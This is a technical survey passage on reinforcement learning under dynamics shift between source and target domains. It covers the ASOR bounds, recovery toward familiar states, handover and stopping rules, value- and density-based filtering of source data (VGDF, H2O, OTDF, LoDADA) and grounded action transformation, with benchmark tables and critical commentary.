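ASOR's theory replaces equal accessibility with a milder condition. Any move that takes one step in one environment must take at most M steps in the others, and the detour must change the reward by at most R_s. SRPO's assumption is the special case M = 1 and R_s = 0. In the lava gridworld, M is 3 and R_s is 0.03. Under this condition,

return of ASOR's policy ≥ best return − (2R_s + 6L + 2R_max ε)/(1 − γ)

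L measures how strongly the reward depends directly on the action. It is 0.001 for the hopper and the walker, where the maximum reward is about 4. ε is the upper limit that the constraint places on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence) between the two state distributions.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), enters this bound linearly but is squared in the earlier bound on single-step mismatch. For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the last term here is 2, out of a possible return of 100. The earlier bound permits a loss of up to 198 for a mismatch of the same nominal size.

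That comparison makes ASOR look better than it should. The earlier bound starts from the mismatch in one step and must allow for all the drift that follows, whereas ε compares the states visited over a whole run, so it already includes the drift. The bound should also use the square root of the divergence, as Pinsker's inequality does, which would raise the last term from 2 to about 14. In the lava gridworld, the detour term alone is 2 × 0.03/0.01 = 6, even though the best possible return is 1. Xue and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the best path in some versions of an environment, but not in others, crosses a cell with a reward of −100, raising R_s to 100.

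### ASOR in experiments

For the offline tests, Xue and colleagues recorded data from three versions of each simulated robot: the standard one, one with triple the body mass, and one moving through a medium ten times as dense. The base algorithm was MAPLE, which uses a context encoder. Scores in the table are normalized to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over four training runs.

| Dataset | CQL | MAPLE | MAPLE + DARA | MAPLE + SRPO | MAPLE + ASOR |
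|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Walker, medium | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Half cheetah, medium | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

ASOR has the best average, but the hopper accounts for about two thirds of its total gain over MAPLE. On two walker datasets, plain CQL beat every method built on MAPLE by a wide margin. Xue and colleagues attribute CQL's low average to its lack of a mechanism for dynamics shift, but that does not explain why it beat the MAPLE-based methods on those two datasets. Adding a correction to MAPLE cannot make up for MAPLE being a poor choice for a dataset.

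Variants of ASOR show where its gain comes from. When Xue and colleagues split the states at random into positive and negative examples, the average fell to 0.34, slightly below MAPLE alone, so an added reward from a badly trained discriminator does not help. Selecting states by value alone gave 0.39, about the same as SRPO, which also relies only on value. Selecting them by visit counts alone gave 0.40, so both criteria contribute to the gain.

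Online tests varied wind, joint damping and, in a driving simulator, traffic density. ASOR improved its base algorithm greatly on the walker and the ant but only marginally on the half cheetah. Xue and colleagues say this is because the half cheetah cannot fall over, so a change in dynamics hardly alters which states it can reach. On the walker, ASOR's added term dropped sharply when the robot was about to fall, while the ordinary reward barely changed.

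The largest test used ten maps of an obstacle-race video game, in which trampolines, conveyor belts and swinging hammers behave differently from map to map.

| Measure | PPO | PPO + SRPO | PPO + ASOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.554 |
| Success rate | 36.1% | 37.6% | 38.7% |
| Trapped | 1.2% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Unnecessary jumps | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

Jumping is part of the best route on maps with large height differences but wastes time on flat ones, so the drop in unnecessary jumps matches the theory's prediction. The success rate rose much less, by 2.6 percentage points. The scores come from the last million of six million training steps, so they measure how well an agent learns ten maps at once, not how well it would perform on a new map.

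### Returning to states that the data cover

An offline algorithm trains its policy only at states in the dataset. If a push or an odd action puts a robot in a posture outside the dataset, the policy's output there is more or less arbitrary, and the next posture may be even further from the data. A dynamics shift can cause the same problem, because the target's physics may put the robot in postures that never occurred in the source.

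CQL's pessimism about unfamiliar actions applies only at states in the data. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) extends this pessimism to unfamiliar states. Its algorithm trains several dynamics models on the same data, treats a state as unfamiliar if their predictions of what follows it differ, and lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar states. A policy trained to maximize estimated value then tends to avoid these states or move back towards the data.

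Zhang and colleagues' state deviation correction (SDC), from 2022, trains the return directly. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, describe its steps ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning absent from the data):

1. Take a recorded state s and add random noise to obtain a nearby state ŝ.
2. Use a learned dynamics model to predict where the policy's action at ŝ would lead.
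3. Use another model, trained on pairs of consecutive states, to generate the states that normally follow s.
4. Adjust the policy so that the predictions from steps 2 and 3 agree.

If the recordings show a torso leaning forward by 10 degrees and then by 8, SDC trains the robot to aim for 8 degrees even after being knocked to 12.

*Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) presents OSR, a simpler method with the same goal. OSR uses an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to another. The model predicts an action from the noisy state ŝ and the recorded next state s′, and the policy is trained to choose actions close to it at ŝ.

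The same researchers also objected that automatically returning to the data may be too cautious, because returning is not always the best action. Their paper *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) proposes C-CQL instead, which raises the estimated value of the inverse model's action at ŝ and lowers that of the policy's own choice. C-CQL is identical to CQL when there is no noise, and with noise it approximates a version of SDC that also seeks immediate reward.

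Jiang and colleagues tested CQL, SDC and C-CQL by adding noise to the robots' observations. The policies were trained on medium-expert data, and the table gives normalized scores.

| Robot | Noise | CQL | SDC | C-CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | slight | 56.2 | 100.9 | 99.1 |
| Half cheetah | large | 42.1 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| Walker | slight | 81.1 | 102.7 | 110.3 |
| Walker | large | 52.0 | 95.6 | 106.7 |
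| Hopper | slight | 110.4 | 112.3 | 112.5 |
| Hopper | large | 74.5 | 74.3 | 71.0 |

Training the policy to return to familiar states helped greatly on the half cheetah and the walker. On the hopper, it helped little under slight noise and not at all under large noise. The noise affected only the robots' observations, and their physics were the same in training and testing.

These methods learn their models from the training environment. An inverse model trained on recordings of an undamaged robot will output a push from the knee to recover balance. If the knee doesn't work in the target environment, that action will be wrong when the robot is losing its balance.

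BOSA, a 2023 method for fixed source and target datasets, handles the change in dynamics with support constraints. It restricts the policy to actions that the data support, and it learns values only from transitions that are likely enough under a model of the target dynamics. It would therefore not learn values from source transitions in which the bad knee pushes back.

### Climbing the data density

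Another way to return the agent to familiar states is to estimate how densely the data cover each region of the state space, then move in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The hard part is turning this direction into an action. *CDSA* (2024) does so with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that would shift the state in the required direction. This gave more stable results than first predicting the next state and following the density from there.

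Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, avoided the conversion altogether. They worked with a robot arm whose actions are small displacements of its gripper, and trained an encoder that turns each camera image into a point in three-dimensional space, such that

encoding of next image = encoding of current image + action

The direction in which density increases in that space is therefore already an action. The final command is a weighted average of this recovery action and the ordinary policy's action, with more weight on recovery where the density is low. The ordinary policy was trained by behaviour cloning, which copies demonstrated actions and uses no reward.

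After 120 human demonstrations, the robot had to pick up a small bin and drop it into a larger one. The table gives the share of trials the robot completed.

| Condition | Policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and drop | 25% | 55% |
| Recorded actions shifted by one time step | 0% | 50% |
| Gripper displaced at the start | 10% | 70% |
| A different task: pushing the bin | 20% | 25% |

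The second row shows results with a simulated delay between camera and arm in the demonstrations, which made the policy useless without recovery. The displacement test is the most direct evidence from hardware that recovery works, though Reichlin and colleagues placed the bin where the policy could normally complete the task. Recovery barely improved performance on the pushing task.

A gripper moving through free space can easily return to familiar states, because it can move in any direction and never has to pass through worse states on the way back. A walking robot that is tipping over cannot simply move its torso towards states that the data covers more densely.

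### Handing over or stopping

When conditions look unfamiliar, a robot can also give control to something more dependable than the learned policy. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, combined a policy trained in simulation with a hand-written controller that was safe but inefficient. They trained several copies of the policy and used the spread of their proposed actions as a measure of uncertainty. Both the policy and the controller supply a mean action μ and a variance σ², and the robot acts on

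μ = (μ_policy σ²_controller + μ_controller σ²_policy) / (σ²_policy + σ²_controller)

Suppose the policy outputs a speed of 0.8, the controller outputs 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.04. The combined speed is 0.5. If the policy's variance rises to 0.36 in an unfamiliar corridor, the combined speed falls to 0.26, close to the controller's 0.2. The handover is gradual, which avoids the jerky motion that abrupt switching can cause.

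The method was tested on a wheeled robot on two routes through a cluttered office. The learned policy alone collided on both. The controller alone completed them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the combination in 135 and 117. On a robot arm, the policy alone reached 78.6% of its goals, while the controller and the combination each reached 98.2%. The combination also kept the arm in more flexible postures than the controller did, except near unfamiliar goals, where it relied on the controller and had the same weaknesses.

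This is one of the few approaches here that has been tested across a real gap between simulator and robot. It needs a controller that works in the target, and for many tasks nobody has one. It also relies on the copies producing different outputs in unfamiliar conditions. If the only change is a dead joint, the robot may still be in a familiar posture, and all the copies may output the same wrong torque.

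If there is no controller to take over, the agent can stop. *Learning When to Stop* analyses this option for an agent that imitates an expert. The agent has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the source, but only of the same expert's states in the target. Many policies may be consistent with the source recordings. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, runs one such policy and uses a few others as validators. It stops at the first state where any validator would act differently.

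For any change in dynamics, the theory guarantees that the agent rarely stops in the source and that its expected cost in the target before stopping is close to what the expert would have incurred up to that point. A symmetry argument shows why a small set of validators is enough, however long the task. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool of policies, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the running policy, so the challenger is strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With twenty validators, the chance of missing the challenger's disagreement is therefore below 5%. The full proof uses a game between challenger and validators to extend this to every policy in the pool, including the expert's.

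Neither guarantee prevents the agent from stopping immediately in the target environment. The theory also assigns no penalty for what happens after the agent stops. This is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but not for a robot in the middle of a stride. Training against worst-case dynamics instead aims for a policy that can keep operating.

### Familiar does not mean good

Coverage measures how often a state appears in the data, not whether it is desirable. The lava gridworld shows that a state harmless in one environment can be fatal in another. Even when the dynamics don't change, a dataset can consist mostly of bad states, so an agent that returns to the nearest familiar state may return to a bad one.

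Mao and colleagues address this with value-aware correction, in a method called SCAS. Let N(s′ | s) be the probability that s′ follows s in the data. SCAS replaces it as the destination with

N*(s′ | s) ∝ N(s′ | s) × exp(αV(s′))

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary correction, while at α = 1 a next state worth one unit more than another counts about 2.7 times as much. As in SDC, training moves the next state predicted when the policy acts from ŝ towards recorded next states, but it gives the most weight to those with a higher value than s.

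Mao and colleagues tested all three correction methods on twelve locomotion datasets and six in which a simulated ant navigates a maze. The table gives the sums of the normalized scores.

| Tasks | CQL | OSR | SDC | SCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 708.9 | 606.7 | 714.6 | 810.1 |
| Maze | 218.0 | 185.2 | 289.2 | 410.8 |

SDC is built on CQL and barely beats its total score for locomotion, so returning the agent to familiar states without regard to their value added almost nothing there. SCAS scored much higher, although most of its lead over SDC came from the hopper. The clearest example is the hopper's random data, collected by an untrained policy, on which SCAS scored 31.4, OSR 3.7 and SDC 3.1. On the walker's random data, all three scored below 2, perhaps because there were few good states to return to.

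Mao and colleagues trained on the standard datasets, then tested the agents with noise added to the robots' actions for part of each episode. SCAS scored higher than CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance, and its score fell less as the disturbance grew. Noise on actions changes the probability of the next state, so it is closer to a dynamics shift than noise on observations. But the noise is random and temporary, whereas a disabled knee joint fails in the same way at every step.

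SCAS still cannot lead the agent to new states. N* is zero wherever N is zero, for any α, and Mao and colleagues prove that the correction term favours only actions found in the data. They present this as an advantage because it prevents the inflated value estimates that SDC and OSR produce when run without CQL. The values also come from the training environment, so if leaning on the knee had a high value there, SCAS will guide the robot back to leaning on it.

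Pessimism about unfamiliar states has a similar drawback. Li and colleagues' algorithm lowers the value of an unfamiliar state more if its estimated value is high, on the grounds that high estimates do the most harm when they are wrong. But when a high estimate is right, the penalty steers the agent away from its best option.

Some tasks require an agent to leave the states covered by its training data. Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed several regions from a navigation dataset, including the one around the goal, so an agent confined to familiar states could never reach the goal. Their method trains the policy to reconstruct the states it receives, so that it learns features that carry over to unseen states. The method improved on the competing baseline by 167%.

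## Selecting and weighting source data

Penalizing a mismatched transition lowers the estimated value of the action that led to it, even when that action would work just as well in the target domain. The alternative is to leave rewards unchanged and select or weight the source transitions the agent learns from.

Xu and colleagues, whose bound on single-step mismatch appears above, illustrate the problem with a gridworld where the agent must leave a room to reach a goal. The source and target have different layouts, and at four positions a particular action leads to different cells in the two. The best route needs some of these actions, but DARC penalises them, so it underestimates their values and the agent stays in the room.

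The penalty can be very large even when the mismatch hardly affects the return. If a move in this gridworld always leads to cell A in the source but does so with probability 0.001 in the target, the correction is ln 0.001, or about −6.9, every time the agent makes the move. But the return hardly changes, because the two possible next cells have similar values in the target.

### When two next states are interchangeable

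The critic moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). The reward depends only on the state and action, so a dynamics shift can change this sum only through V(s′). Suppose an action leads to a state worth 80 in the source and to one worth 79.5 in the target. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the critic moves towards 80.2 when it learns from the source transition and 79.7 when it learns from the target transition. The source transition is therefore almost as good as the target one for estimating values, even if the two next states look very different.

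Xu and colleagues base a second bound on this argument. For any policy,

target return ≥ source return − γ/(1 − γ) × G

For a given state and action, the next state has an average target value under each domain's dynamics. G is the mean absolute difference between these two averages over the states and actions that the policy visits in the source.

At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of G is 99, so if G is 0.1, the bound permits a loss of 9.9 in a problem where returns can reach 100. This bound is never looser than the one based on total variation, because no value exceeds R/(1 − γ), and it can be far tighter. G is 0 for the equally good footholds described earlier. It is also close to 0 for the two nearly identical deterministic simulators, unless the small difference between them determines whether the robot falls.

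### Value-guided data filtering

G is hard to compute because it depends on values in the target domain, which the agent hasn't learned yet. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, value-guided data filtering (VGDF), estimates these values during training. It assumes an online source and limited online access to the target, typically one target step for every ten source steps.

1. Train several models of the target dynamics on the target transitions collected so far.
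2. Take a source transition (s, a, s′) and have each model predict where action a would have led in the target.
3. Estimate the value of each imagined next state with the critic, and fit a Gaussian distribution to these values.
4. Estimate the value of the source next state s′ with the same critic, and compute its likelihood under that Gaussian.
5. Keep the 25% of each source batch with the highest likelihood, and train the critic on them together with target transitions.

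Suppose the imagined next states have an average value of 50 with a spread of 2. A source next state with a value of 51 has 88% of the maximum likelihood, and one with a value of 60 has almost none. Where the target models disagree, the Gaussian is wide and low, so even a perfect match gets a low likelihood. With a spread of 20, its likelihood is a tenth of what it would be with a spread of 2. Source transitions therefore tend to rank higher in regions where the target models agree.

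Xu and colleagues rank transitions by value gap instead of setting a maximum gap, because the scale of values differs between tasks and values keep changing during training. But this means VGDF always keeps a quarter of each batch, even if every transition in it is misleading, and discards the rest even if the two domains are identical. In their tests, quotas up to 50% worked about equally well.

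Most of the training data comes from the source, so what the agent tries there also matters. VGDF trains a separate exploration policy to collect the source data. This policy maximises the higher of two critics' estimates, so it tends to try actions that might turn out to be good. The main policy, trained with ordinary soft actor-critic, collects the target data. Without the exploration policy, learning was slower in three of four environments.

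VGDF's weak point is that both of its estimates rely on scarce data. The target models learn only from target transitions but must make predictions for source states and actions that those transitions may not cover. The critic learns from source transitions selected using its own estimates, so an early mistake can exclude the data that would correct it. Xu and colleagues list the method's reliance on an ensemble of dynamics models as a limitation.

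In four of the eight tasks tested online, VGDF matched or beat an agent trained on ten times as many target transitions, although plain mixing and fine-tuning also performed well in some of them.

### VGDF with a fixed source dataset

If the source is offline, the bound gains a term that grows as the learned policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Xu and colleagues therefore add behaviour cloning, which keeps the two policies close. They tested this version on three simulated robots, with medium-quality source data and 100,000 steps in the target. They compared it with other methods, including H2O, which weights source data by density ratio and was introduced in *When to Trust Your Simulator* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). The table gives returns for two of the six tasks.

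| Task | CQL, source data only | Half source, half target data | H2O | VGDF + behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, broken back thigh joint | 1,128 | 2,439 | 5,761 | 4,834 |
| Hopper, short feet | 399 | 2,144 | 868 | 3,060 |

VGDF with behaviour cloning scored highest on four of the six tasks, including all three in which the robot had altered limbs. H2O scored highest on the other two, both with a broken joint. The comparison somewhat disadvantages H2O, because Niu and colleagues designed it for the opposite arrangement, a live source and a fixed target dataset.

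### Weighting by density ratio

H2O, short for hybrid offline-and-online reinforcement learning, trains on simulated transitions and real recordings together. It changes the critic's training in two ways.

The first approach is importance weighting. H2O multiplies the critic's squared error on each source transition by the density ratio, which it estimates with DARC's two classifiers. Transitions from the target dataset need no weight and supply half of the loss.

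The second is a penalty on estimated values, which adds this term to the critic's loss:

β × [log Σ ω(s, a) exp(Q(s, a)) − average of Q over the target dataset]

Here ω(s, a) is the share of the total estimated KL divergence at state s and action a. Minimising the term lowers Q where the divergence is large and raises it on the target data. CQL uses the same method to lower Q for unfamiliar actions.

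Niu and colleagues show that this penalty acts approximately like a change in the reward. It subtracts

β × (ω − d_target)/(d_target + d_source)

where d_target and d_source are the frequencies of the state and action in the target dataset and under the current policy in the simulator. Suppose a pair accounts for 3% of the mismatch, 1% of the target data and 3% of the simulated data. The reward falls by β × 0.02/0.04, or 0.5β. If the pair accounts for only 0.5% of the mismatch and 2% of the target data, the reward rises by 0.3β. H2O therefore does not leave rewards entirely alone, but its correction also depends on how much target data covers a state and action.

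The simulated tests used the half cheetah. The target was the standard robot, and the source had either double gravity, 0.3 times the friction or random noise on the actions. With medium and medium-replay target data, H2O had the highest return in all six tasks. With medium-expert data, DARC had the highest return in all three, although two were almost ties. In the third, which had reduced friction, DARC scored 9,038 and H2O scored 6,745. Niu and colleagues also tried H2O on a physical wheel-legged robot.

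They removed parts of the method in turn on one task, with double gravity and medium-replay data.

| Version | Return |
|---|---|
| Full H2O | 6,813 |
| Same value penalty everywhere | 6,675 |
| No value penalty | 6,501 |
| No density-ratio weights | 4,721 |
| Neither penalty nor weights | 5,290 |
| CQL on the target data, without the simulator | 5,774 |

The weights improved H2O's performance far more than the penalty did. Without the weights, H2O did worse than an algorithm that never used the simulator. This is surprising because importance weighting did poorly in DARC's experiments. It probably worked better in H2O because H2O's critic also learns directly from target transitions, which limits the damage from a few extreme weights.

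### Comparing how often whole transitions occur

A density ratio measures only what happens after an action. But stored data can also mislead because an older policy collected it and visited different states. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *OMPO*, treat both problems as a difference in transition occupancy:

ρ(s, a, s′) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t × Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a, s_{t+1} = s′)

This is the discounted frequency of a whole transition, and it depends on the policy as well as the dynamics. Their method, occupancy-matching policy optimisation (OMPO), keeps a small local buffer of fresh transitions, collected by the current policy under the current dynamics, and a global buffer of older ones. A discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Its output gives a log ratio that adjusts the objective:

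log r(s, a) − α × log(ρ_stored / ρ_current)

The adjustment penalises transitions that are common in the stored data but rare in the fresh data. Another term, also weighted by α, discourages the policy from straying too far from the stored data.

OMPO uses how often each dataset contains a given state and action, information that DARC removes by design. In the earlier classifier example, removing it reduced DARC's penalty from 3.69 to 2.30. With buffers of equal size, OMPO would use the full 3.69 and then scale it by α.

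This lets one algorithm handle old data, a fixed difference between simulator and target, and dynamics that change over time. Luo and colleagues report that OMPO outperformed specialised methods in all three settings on simulated walking robots and robot arms, and that it did particularly well when combined with domain randomisation. However, OMPO needs fresh experience for its local buffer, so it cannot work from a fixed target dataset alone.

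### Learning which next states fit

Several newer methods work with two fixed datasets. Wen, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a score for how well a next state fits a state and action under the target dynamics. Their method, IGDF, uses two networks, φ and ψ, each of which outputs a list of numbers:

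h(s, a, s′) = exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(s′))

Each training example takes a state and action from the target data, the next state that followed, and several next states from the source data. The networks learn to give the true next state a larger share of the total score. If φ · ψ is 2 for the true next state and 0 for each of three source states, their scores are e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁰ = 1, so the true state's share is 7.4/10.4, or 71%. IGDF then keeps the source transitions with the highest scores and gives more weight to the higher-scoring ones among them.

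Wen and colleagues report that with 10% of the target data, IGDF reached 89.2% of the performance that leading methods achieve with all of it. But the wrong answers IGDF trains on can come from anywhere in the source dataset, so many of them are easy to reject. For example, a robot in mid-stride won't be lying on its back a moment later, whatever the state of its knee. The networks can learn to reject such cases without learning much about the dynamics shift.

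### Matching datasets by optimal transport

In *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used about 5,000 target transitions, whereas a 10% sample of a standard target dataset can contain tens of thousands or more. They argued that a network trained on so few transitions to measure the mismatch between source and target data is likely to overfit. Their method, OTDF, measures the mismatch without training a network.

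OTDF joins each transition's state, action and next state into one vector and measures the distance between source and target vectors. Optimal transport then assigns the source transitions to the target ones so that the total distance is as small as possible and every target transition receives an equal share of the source data. A source transition scores well if it is close to the target transitions it is assigned to. With a million source transitions and 5,000 target ones, the calculation takes less than five minutes on a GPU.

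OTDF keeps the best 80% of each source batch and gives each transition a weight between 0.37 and 1 according to its score. Keeping all of the source data or none of it did worse in tests.

The equal shares can produce odd scores. Suppose each transition is a single number, with source transitions at 0 and 1 and target transitions at 0 and 10. Each target transition must receive one source transition, so the plan with the least total movement assigns 0 to 0 and 1 to 10. The source transition at 1 gets a poor score even though it is close to the target transition at 0. *Transport or Discard*, a 2026 conference paper, raises this kind of objection to both standard optimal transport and nearest-neighbour methods. These methods only rank the source data, so performance depends on a hand-tuned cut-off when nobody knows how much the domains overlap. Its method instead learns weights for the source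 data through "unbalanced" transport, which relaxes the equal shares.

OTDF's distance includes the state and action as well as the next state. A source transition from a posture missing from the 5,000 target transitions therefore looks mismatched even if the dynamics there are the same. DARC uses its second classifier to avoid this confusion.

The second half of OTDF constrains the policy to stay close to the target dataset. A generative model learns which actions the target data contains in each state, and the policy is penalised for actions to which the model assigns low probability. Without this constraint, the policy can drift towards the behaviour in the much larger source dataset. Performance dropped when Lyu and colleagues removed the constraint, though its best strength varied by task.

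OTDF builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that learns values without evaluating actions outside the data. The table compares OTDF with plain mixing, which here means training IQL on both datasets. Each figure is the average normalized score over nine combinations of source and target data quality.

| Robot | Limb size: plain mixing | Limb size: OTDF | Gravity: plain mixing | Gravity: OTDF |
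|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 21.7 | 28.3 | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| Hopper | 12.6 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 30.7 |
| Walker | 18.1 | 44.3 | 30.7 | 40.6 |
| Ant | 36.3 | 59.4 | 12.7 | 29.7 |

Across all robots, OTDF's total score was 59.7% higher than plain mixing's when limb sizes changed and 40.7% higher when gravity changed, though it did worse than plain mixing on the hopper with altered limbs and on the half cheetah with altered gravity. With 5,000 target transitions, DARA, BOSA, SRPO and IGDF never beat plain mixing's total by more than about 3%.

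These results do not show how much of the gain comes from the filter, because a constraint that keeps the policy close to the target data is especially valuable when that data comes from an expert. On the ant with altered limbs, using medium source data, the score rose from 36.2 to 85.4 with expert target data but only from 38.7 to 39.4 with medium target data.

### Local mismatch

*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces LoDADA, a method that estimates the dynamics mismatch separately for each region of the state space, because the mismatch can vary between regions. For example, a damaged knee changes the dynamics while the leg carries weight but may have little effect while the leg swings forward.

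1. Group the target data's next states into clusters, usually 30 or 50 for the simulated robots.
2. Assign each source transition to the cluster nearest to its next state, and discard those far from every cluster.
3. In each cluster, train a classifier to tell from the state and action alone whether a transition came from the source or the target.
4. Use the classifier's outputs to estimate the cluster's KL divergence.
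5. Keep 90% of the source transitions in clusters with low divergence, 80% in the middle group and 70% in those with high divergence.

Because the next states in a cluster are already similar, the classifier tests whether the same kinds of states and actions lead to them in both domains. Suppose a cluster holds 400 source and 100 target transitions, and the classifier gives a source transition a 10% probability of coming from the target, which is odds of 0.11. Dividing by the cluster's overall target-to-source odds of 0.25 gives a density ratio of 0.44, so the transition contributes ln(1/0.44), or 0.81, to the cluster's average.

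The proof that this backward comparison measures the dynamics relies on both datasets having the same distribution of states and actions. In practice, the datasets come from different policies, so the classifier may also detect differences in behaviour.

LoDADA then trains IQL on the retained transitions, with a constraint like OTDF's. It also gives more weight to source transitions that match the target better. Each retained source transition counts at least as much as a target transition, whereas in OTDF a source transition never counts for more than a target one.

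The paper tests LoDADA on the ODRL benchmark's four walking robots, with a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions, both of medium quality. LoDADA's strongest competitor on the gravity and friction tasks is the method from *DmC* (2025), which estimates mismatch from nearest-neighbour distances and uses a diffusion model to generate extra transitions close to the target data. The table gives total normalized scores over 32 gravity and friction tasks.

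| BOSA | DARA | Plain mixing (IQL) | IGDF | OTDF | DmC | LoDADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 826 | 887 | 895 | 917 | 1,007 | 1,045 | 1,207 |

LoDADA's total score is 15.5% higher than DmC's and 19.9% higher than OTDF's. On tasks with altered limbs, its total was 32.7% higher than that of OTDF, the next best method, and it scored highest on 13 of 16 tasks. It also had the highest total scores in an ant maze and on tasks with a simulated robot hand.

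Three of the 32 gravity and friction tasks account for about half of LoDADA's lead over DmC. The largest difference is on the half cheetah at five times normal gravity, where LoDADA scored 71.1 and DmC 40.2. On the same robot with a tenth of normal friction, plain mixing scored 23.7 and LoDADA 10.0. OTDF's advantage over plain mixing is 12.5% here, smaller than in its own paper, although the two papers used different tasks and mixtures of data quality.

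To vary the mismatch by region, a further test divided the source data's next states into 15 regions and added different amounts of noise to different groups of them, leaving the target unchanged. LoDADA's total score was 29.3% higher than that of OTDF, again the next best method. On the hopper with five noise levels, at the mildest setting, LoDADA scored 40.3, OTDF 22.3 and IGDF 15.8. The test suits LoDADA unusually well because it drew the regions with the same clustering algorithm that LoDADA uses, and a real fault need not follow such boundaries.

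In other experiments, LoDADA performed worse with too few clusters, which combine regions with different dynamics, and with too many, which leave too little data in each. Removing the constraint hurt performance badly, but adding the same constraint to the competing methods did not fully close their gap with LoDADA. LoDADA's filtering takes longer than IGDF's but much less time than OTDF's.

### How much to discard

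More aggressive filtering also lowered LoDADA's scores, because it removed whole parts of the state space from the training data. VGDF keeps 25% of each source batch, OTDF keeps 80%, and LoDADA keeps at least 70% of each cluster. VGDF's agent can collect more source experience, but OTDF and LoDADA are limited to a fixed source dataset.

Source data that resembles the target domain is not always useful. An agent may learn little about walking from a recording of a robot stumbling, even if the recording matches the target's physics perfectly. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) therefore selects data by value as well as dynamics.

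*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) argues that filtering in general may keep few transitions and discard useful ones. When only the dynamics differ, a rejected source transition still contains a valid state, a valid action and the correct reward for them, and only its next state may be wrong.

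## Correcting the source transitions

When only the next state of a source transition is wrong, an engineer can try to repair the transition instead of penalising or discarding it. One way is to change the next state to whatever the action would have produced in the target. Another is to keep both states and change the action to one that would lead from the first to the second in the target. Some recent methods generate new transitions. All of these approaches need a model of the target's dynamics, which they usually have to learn from a few thousand target transitions.

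### Changing the actions that reach the simulator

Grounded action transformation (GAT), which Hanna and Stone published in 2017, makes a simulator behave like the target without access to the simulator's code. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, describe how it works:

1. Run the current policy in both domains and record the transitions.
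2. Train a forward model on the target transitions to predict the next state from the state and action. Train an inverse model on the source transitions to predict which action leads from one state to another.
3. Continue training the policy in the simulator, but replace each action a with the simulator action that has the effect a would have in the target.
4. Repeat until the policy performs well in the target.

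The replacement action in step 3 is

â = inverse_source(s, forward_target(s, a))

For example, suppose a command of 1 moves a cart by 1 in the simulator, but the motor in the target delivers only 80% of the commanded movement. When the agent commands 1 from position 0, the forward model predicts position 0.8, the inverse model returns a command of 0.8, and the simulated cart moves to 0.8. To reach position 1, the agent has to learn to command 1.25, which is also the right command in the target.

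The altered simulator can produce only next states that some simulated action can reach. If the target motor moved 120% as far as the simulated motor for the same command, and neither accepted commands above 1, no simulated command could match the target's longest movement. Similarly, a robot's motors cannot change how fast it falls in mid-air, so no replacement action can reproduce a change in gravity during the fall.

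GAT's forward model also predicts a single next state for each action, which is a problem if the target is noisy. Suppose the cart's motor delivers between 60% and 100% of the command, and the rail ends at 1.1. A command of 1.25 always moves the cart to 1 in GAT's altered simulator, but in the target it sometimes sends the cart off the end. Desai and colleagues' stochastic version, SGAT, predicts a distribution over next states and samples from it, so the agent also experiences these falls during training.

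In a gridworld where the shortest path runs along a cliff and the target sometimes moves the agent in a random direction, GAT's agent always took the shortest path. SGAT's agent earned more reward at every noise level between none and completely random movement. SGAT also did better on a heavier pendulum and a heavier half cheetah when the target was very noisy. On a physical humanoid crossing uneven ground, SGAT's final policy fell in one of ten trials, while GAT's fell in all ten. Without noise, the two performed about equally.

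### Training the transformation as a whole

GAT trains its two models separately, and neither training objective measures how closely the altered simulator resembles the target. In *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) train the whole transformation at once. They treat the task as imitating an expert whose states are recorded but whose actions are not, because the target data contain the movements to reproduce but not the simulator actions that would produce them.

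Generative adversarial reinforced action transformation (GARAT) trains a discriminator to tell transitions in the altered simulator from transitions in the target. The component that alters the actions is itself a policy, and it earns more reward when the discriminator mistakes its transitions for the target's. The agent's own policy stays fixed during this stage, then trains in the altered simulator on its ordinary reward. DARC also trains classifiers to tell source transitions from target transitions, but it uses their output to change the agent's reward and leaves the transitions as they are.

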